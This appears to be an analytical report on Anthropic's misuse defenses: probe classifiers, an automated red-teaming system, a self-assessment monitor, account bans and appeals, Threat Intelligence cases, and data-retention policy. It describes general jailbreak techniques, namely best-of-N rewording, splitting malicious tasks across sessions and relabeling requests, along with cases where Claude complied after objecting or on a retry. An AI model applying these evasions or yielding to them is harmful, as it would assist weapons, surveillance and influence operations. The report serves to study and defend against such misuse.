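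On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The researchers compared four designs:

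| Design | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

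A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and a difference between four and one could easily be due to chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some tests, and the classifiers did not all guard the same Claude model.

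The evidence on cost is much stronger. The final system is about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the comparison, and about 29 times cheaper than the previous system. Anthropic estimated that it would add roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without blocking anything. Anthropic described this rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison overstates the practical improvement, since the previous system flagged only 0.073% of traffic and both intermediate designs flagged less than the final one. Still, at a rate of 1 in 2,000, most people would rarely notice the classifiers.

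The list of contributions gives some idea of how much work it takes to turn a method into a product. Jerry Wei, a founding member of the Safeguards Research Team, led the work on the exchange and two-stage classifiers, and Hoagy Cunningham led the work on how the probes function. Another 14 people, two of whom also developed the probes, are listed under the infrastructure needed to run everything.

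### Automated red-teaming

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. It wanted a tougher test than the bounty could provide, but said it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. It completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Previous goals* (2026).

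The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Both used the same eight questions against three generations of production classifiers, which made 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

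Anthropic's page doesn't name the team that built the system. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported that the system is called Anvil and is built on Claude (*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026). The outlet named Nate Rahn, Chawin Sitawarin and David Huang as the first three authors on Anthropic's fuller account, which Anthropic published on its Safeguards blog. None of the three was among the research team's ten original members. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) links to the blog.

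The human side of the comparison had become fairly weak. In one bounty, 智东西 reports, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Anvil also has tools for reading the classifiers' scores, which attackers on the public service normally can't see. Still, when Anthropic sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, 18 came only from people, 6 only from Anvil and 30 from both.

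The result reflects well on Anthropic's testing but poorly on its classifiers. If software can find serious weaknesses in production defenses within two days, a bounty that finds few of them is weak evidence that those defenses are safe. Outsiders would have trouble using Claude for this, since its safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic turned them on for the attacking model. But an attacker could use a model without such safeguards, and the threat will grow as those models improve, because Anvil generally succeeds more often with more capable models.

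Researchers can also learn from attacks in live traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude for a short assessment of whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. Like the probes, the method adds little compute because it reuses computation from the conversation.

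On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much harm both miss. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high if the method blocked answers, but here a false positive only adds review work. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers and has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

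## What happens after misuse is detected

When one of these systems flags a conversation, Anthropic's mildest response is to add instructions that steer the answer, and the user may never notice. The next step up is to block the answer, as Constitutional Classifiers do for weapons questions.

Steering and blocking affect only a single reply, while warnings and bans apply to the whole account. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations before deciding whether to warn or ban an account. It can also demand proof of identity if an account shows signs of reselling Claude or of operating from a country the company doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

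Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its Usage Policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for signing up from an unsupported location, so a ban doesn't always mean that someone tried to do harm. Banned users can appeal through a form. Consumer-plan users banned for violating the Usage Policy can still log in to export their data.

The latest totals in *System Trust and Reporting*, on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, cover January to June 2026. Anthropic published the same kinds of figures for the previous half-year.

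| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | about 3% | about 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, so the rise could come from more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts. One operator can account for thousands of bans. In a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, one of the two main pools held nearly 5,000 accounts.

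The share of successful appeals more than tripled, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became more willing to admit them. The error rate across all bans could be much lower than 11%, since there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans and people who run throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal. But some people with a good case probably never appealed either.

Anthropic also reports some detections outside the company. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones.

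### Why single conversations are not enough

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed that the users thought they were talking to people or that the studio was charging them for it.

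Other people split up their work on purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less effective once the developer split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions. Repetition can also be a warning sign. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets through.

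Hierarchical summarization, which analyzes summaries of an account's interactions together, is one way to find such patterns. Anthropic uses it to monitor the tool that lets Claude operate a computer and to look for possible cyberattacks. Reviewers don't have to read every interaction, but a summary can leave out an important detail.

Clio, the tool that groups conversations into broad topics, measures how common a kind of use is across Claude's traffic. This can help Anthropic decide which harms need new guardrails, but Clio is much less useful for finding the person responsible for misuse.

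Both tools come from published research by Anthropic staff. Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced Clio in December 2024, and Theodore Sumers and colleagues described hierarchical summarization in February 2025. Sumers, one of the Safeguards Research Team's original ten members, therefore helped create a method that the Safeguards organization now uses.

### The Threat Intelligence team

The most serious cases go to the Threat Intelligence team. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the team's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The team detects suspicious activity through automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the user did and how, and attribute the activity to a person or group if they have enough evidence. They disrupt the activity by banning the accounts. They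 use the findings to strengthen classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and share what they learned with governments, partners and the public when relevant.

Automated detection at this stage includes comparing an account's behavior with typical usage to spot, for example, a sudden spike in activity. According to Anthropic, staff also check internal data against outside reports and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums.

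The team's latest report came out on September 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, secretly using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

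Only one case in the report, involving distillation, targeted Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. The stricter safeguards on these models are probably part of the reason. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on extracting Fable's cyber skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used only two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger models. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so people had less than three of the report's nine months to misuse it. The report also covers only the misuse Anthropic detected.

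### One case from tip to new detections

Anthropic's investigation of an influence operation in the Central African Republic shows how the steps work together. It began with a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip led Anthropic to an account run by a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French material for a local radio station.

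Investigators found that the user supplied the talking points and had Claude turn them into scripts and posts that looked like the work of local journalists. The user also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score the station's staff on their articles. When Claude objected to the political side of the scoring, the user relabeled it in neutral terms and continued. Claude refused to help name real people as militants. Naming them could have led security forces to act against them.

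Anthropic attributed the operation to Politology, an influence group linked to Wagner that Anthropic believes Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. The company removed the account and the organization behind it, then built automated detections based on the operation's behavior to find and block similar operations.

The tip greatly helped Anthropic start the investigation and independently confirm who was involved. It also means outsiders noticed the operation, which was already on the air every day, before Anthropic acted on it. Anthropic rated the operation's reach at four on a six-point scale. It hasn't said whether the new detections have since caught anything, so the case is better evidence that investigations lead to new defenses than that those defenses work.

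Anthropic found other cases through its own detections, including an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Competitors also help, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya.

### What bans achieve, and who learns from the cases

A ban cuts off access to Claude but often does little about what someone has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the system was running on the customer's own computers with other AI models, so the ban had no effect on it.

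Banned users also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. It banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic's defenses made the platform harder to run, but they also shifted part of the problem to other companies. Anthropic had shared its findings with the affected AI labs.

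Anthropic can use what it learns from a case to improve its defenses after it bans an account. After investigating several weapons projects, it launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It also said it was developing new safeguards and training its models using cases in which Claude had helped Chinese security agencies monitor dissidents. In one of those cases, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again.

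Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer sets the most dangerous users apart, and that how well they orchestrate their attacks matters more. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and expanded its "probe detections" to cover the warning signs it had found.

None of these accounts shows the findings reaching the Safeguards Research Team, and there is no public evidence of a regular route from the investigators to the researchers. Anthropic says that Threat Intelligence works with "the broader Safeguards team", and the September report credits the Frontier Red Team with new tests of what models can do for weapons development and military targeting. The mention of probes may point to the research team, because Cunningham and colleagues developed probes for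 the weapons classifiers, but Anthropic doesn't say who expanded the detections. The team probably sees some of the jailbreaks that real attackers use, since it studies jailbreaks.

### The conflict with privacy

All of this requires Anthropic to have conversations it can review. Many businesses had a zero data retention arrangement, under which Anthropic didn't store their prompts or Claude's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that offering this to every customer would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. It set a goal of writing an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards.

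Staff sent the report to the company's leaders on March 29. On May 5, Anthropic decided not to set another public goal with a deadline, and said it had instead begun a major project on data retention for certain future models.

According to Anthropic, the virology platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were doing. After the bans in May, those customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

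The new rule took effect on June 9, when Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as its first "Covered Models", a category for models that could do more damage if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires all prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days, including those on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has since added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list. Older models kept their existing terms. Little changed for users on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

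By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log records each time they do, and the reviewers can't alter it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why many businesses in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The businesses generally accepted the case for monitoring, but many wanted their own staff to do any reviewing.

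On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) described this as a retreat after pushback from businesses and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Competition may therefore have contributed to the change, along with the customers' legal difficulties.

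Customers can keep the data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys, and have software do all of Anthropic's review. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen login details. Warnings go straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

Eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that the system had entered public beta. A day later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described it as a way to detect misuse while maintaining zero data retention. Zero retention applies only to Anthropic's own storage, since the method still needs someone to keep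 the conversations.

### What Anthropic can still learn

It is unclear how much Anthropic will learn about misuse by customers who choose fully automated review. Help Net Security concluded in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that nobody at Anthropic reads the warnings and that customers must have their own staff review them. In its announcement, Anthropic said that review by its employees was not required. It did not say whether it would receive totals or summaries of the warnings, or whether customers would have to report the misuse they confirmed.

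Anthropic will still have some visibility into misuse because it runs the detection software. Even for customers with temporary zero retention, it applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But investigators can learn much less from a blocked answer than from the weeks of conversations they used to trace the operation in Bangui.

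Whether warning a customer helps depends on who is responsible for the misuse. If a criminal steals a bank's access key, the bank has good reason to act on a warning and can judge better than Anthropic which activity is unusual. It has less reason to explain the attack to Anthropic in enough detail to improve the classifiers. If the customer is itself hiding misuse, as the virology platform did, the warning goes to the people hiding it. Anthropic's eligibility checks should make this less likely, but the platform got access through intermediaries.

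Another gap, which Help Net Security pointed out, is that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is. There is a good security reason not to publish the length, since someone who knew it could try to space out an attack so that no window contained enough of it to trigger a warning. But customers also need the length to judge how well the system protects them.

Anthropic makes the strongest case for more visibility into how its models are used in its own September report. It argues, when discussing biology, that safe access will require checks on who the user is and at least the "rudimentary observability" that data retention provides. Nine days earlier, it had announced that customers could hold the data themselves. The two positions are compatible if customers review the warnings well and pass on what they find, but Anthropic has not said how it would check that they do.

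Anthropic has made a similar compromise in its cyber verification program, which controls access for customers doing security work. Participants must allow data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for cyber misuse, but customers who already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join without allowing retention.

### Automating the investigations

In its Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, a system that can investigate attacks effectively with little or no human involvement. The system would start with possible cyberattacks on some of the company's products.

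Speed is a good reason to try automating investigations. In one of the September cases, Anthropic reports, intruders using AI went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigation that takes people days would be too late for that victim, though it could still help later ones. Automation could also suit customers who don't want Anthropic's staff to read their data.

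An automated investigator could repeat the same mistake across many accounts before anyone noticed. The 42,000 overturned bans are a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions to close accounts, even if software gathers the evidence.

The goal was still open after Anthropic updated the Roadmap on October 19, 2026. The company reported no progress on it in that update.
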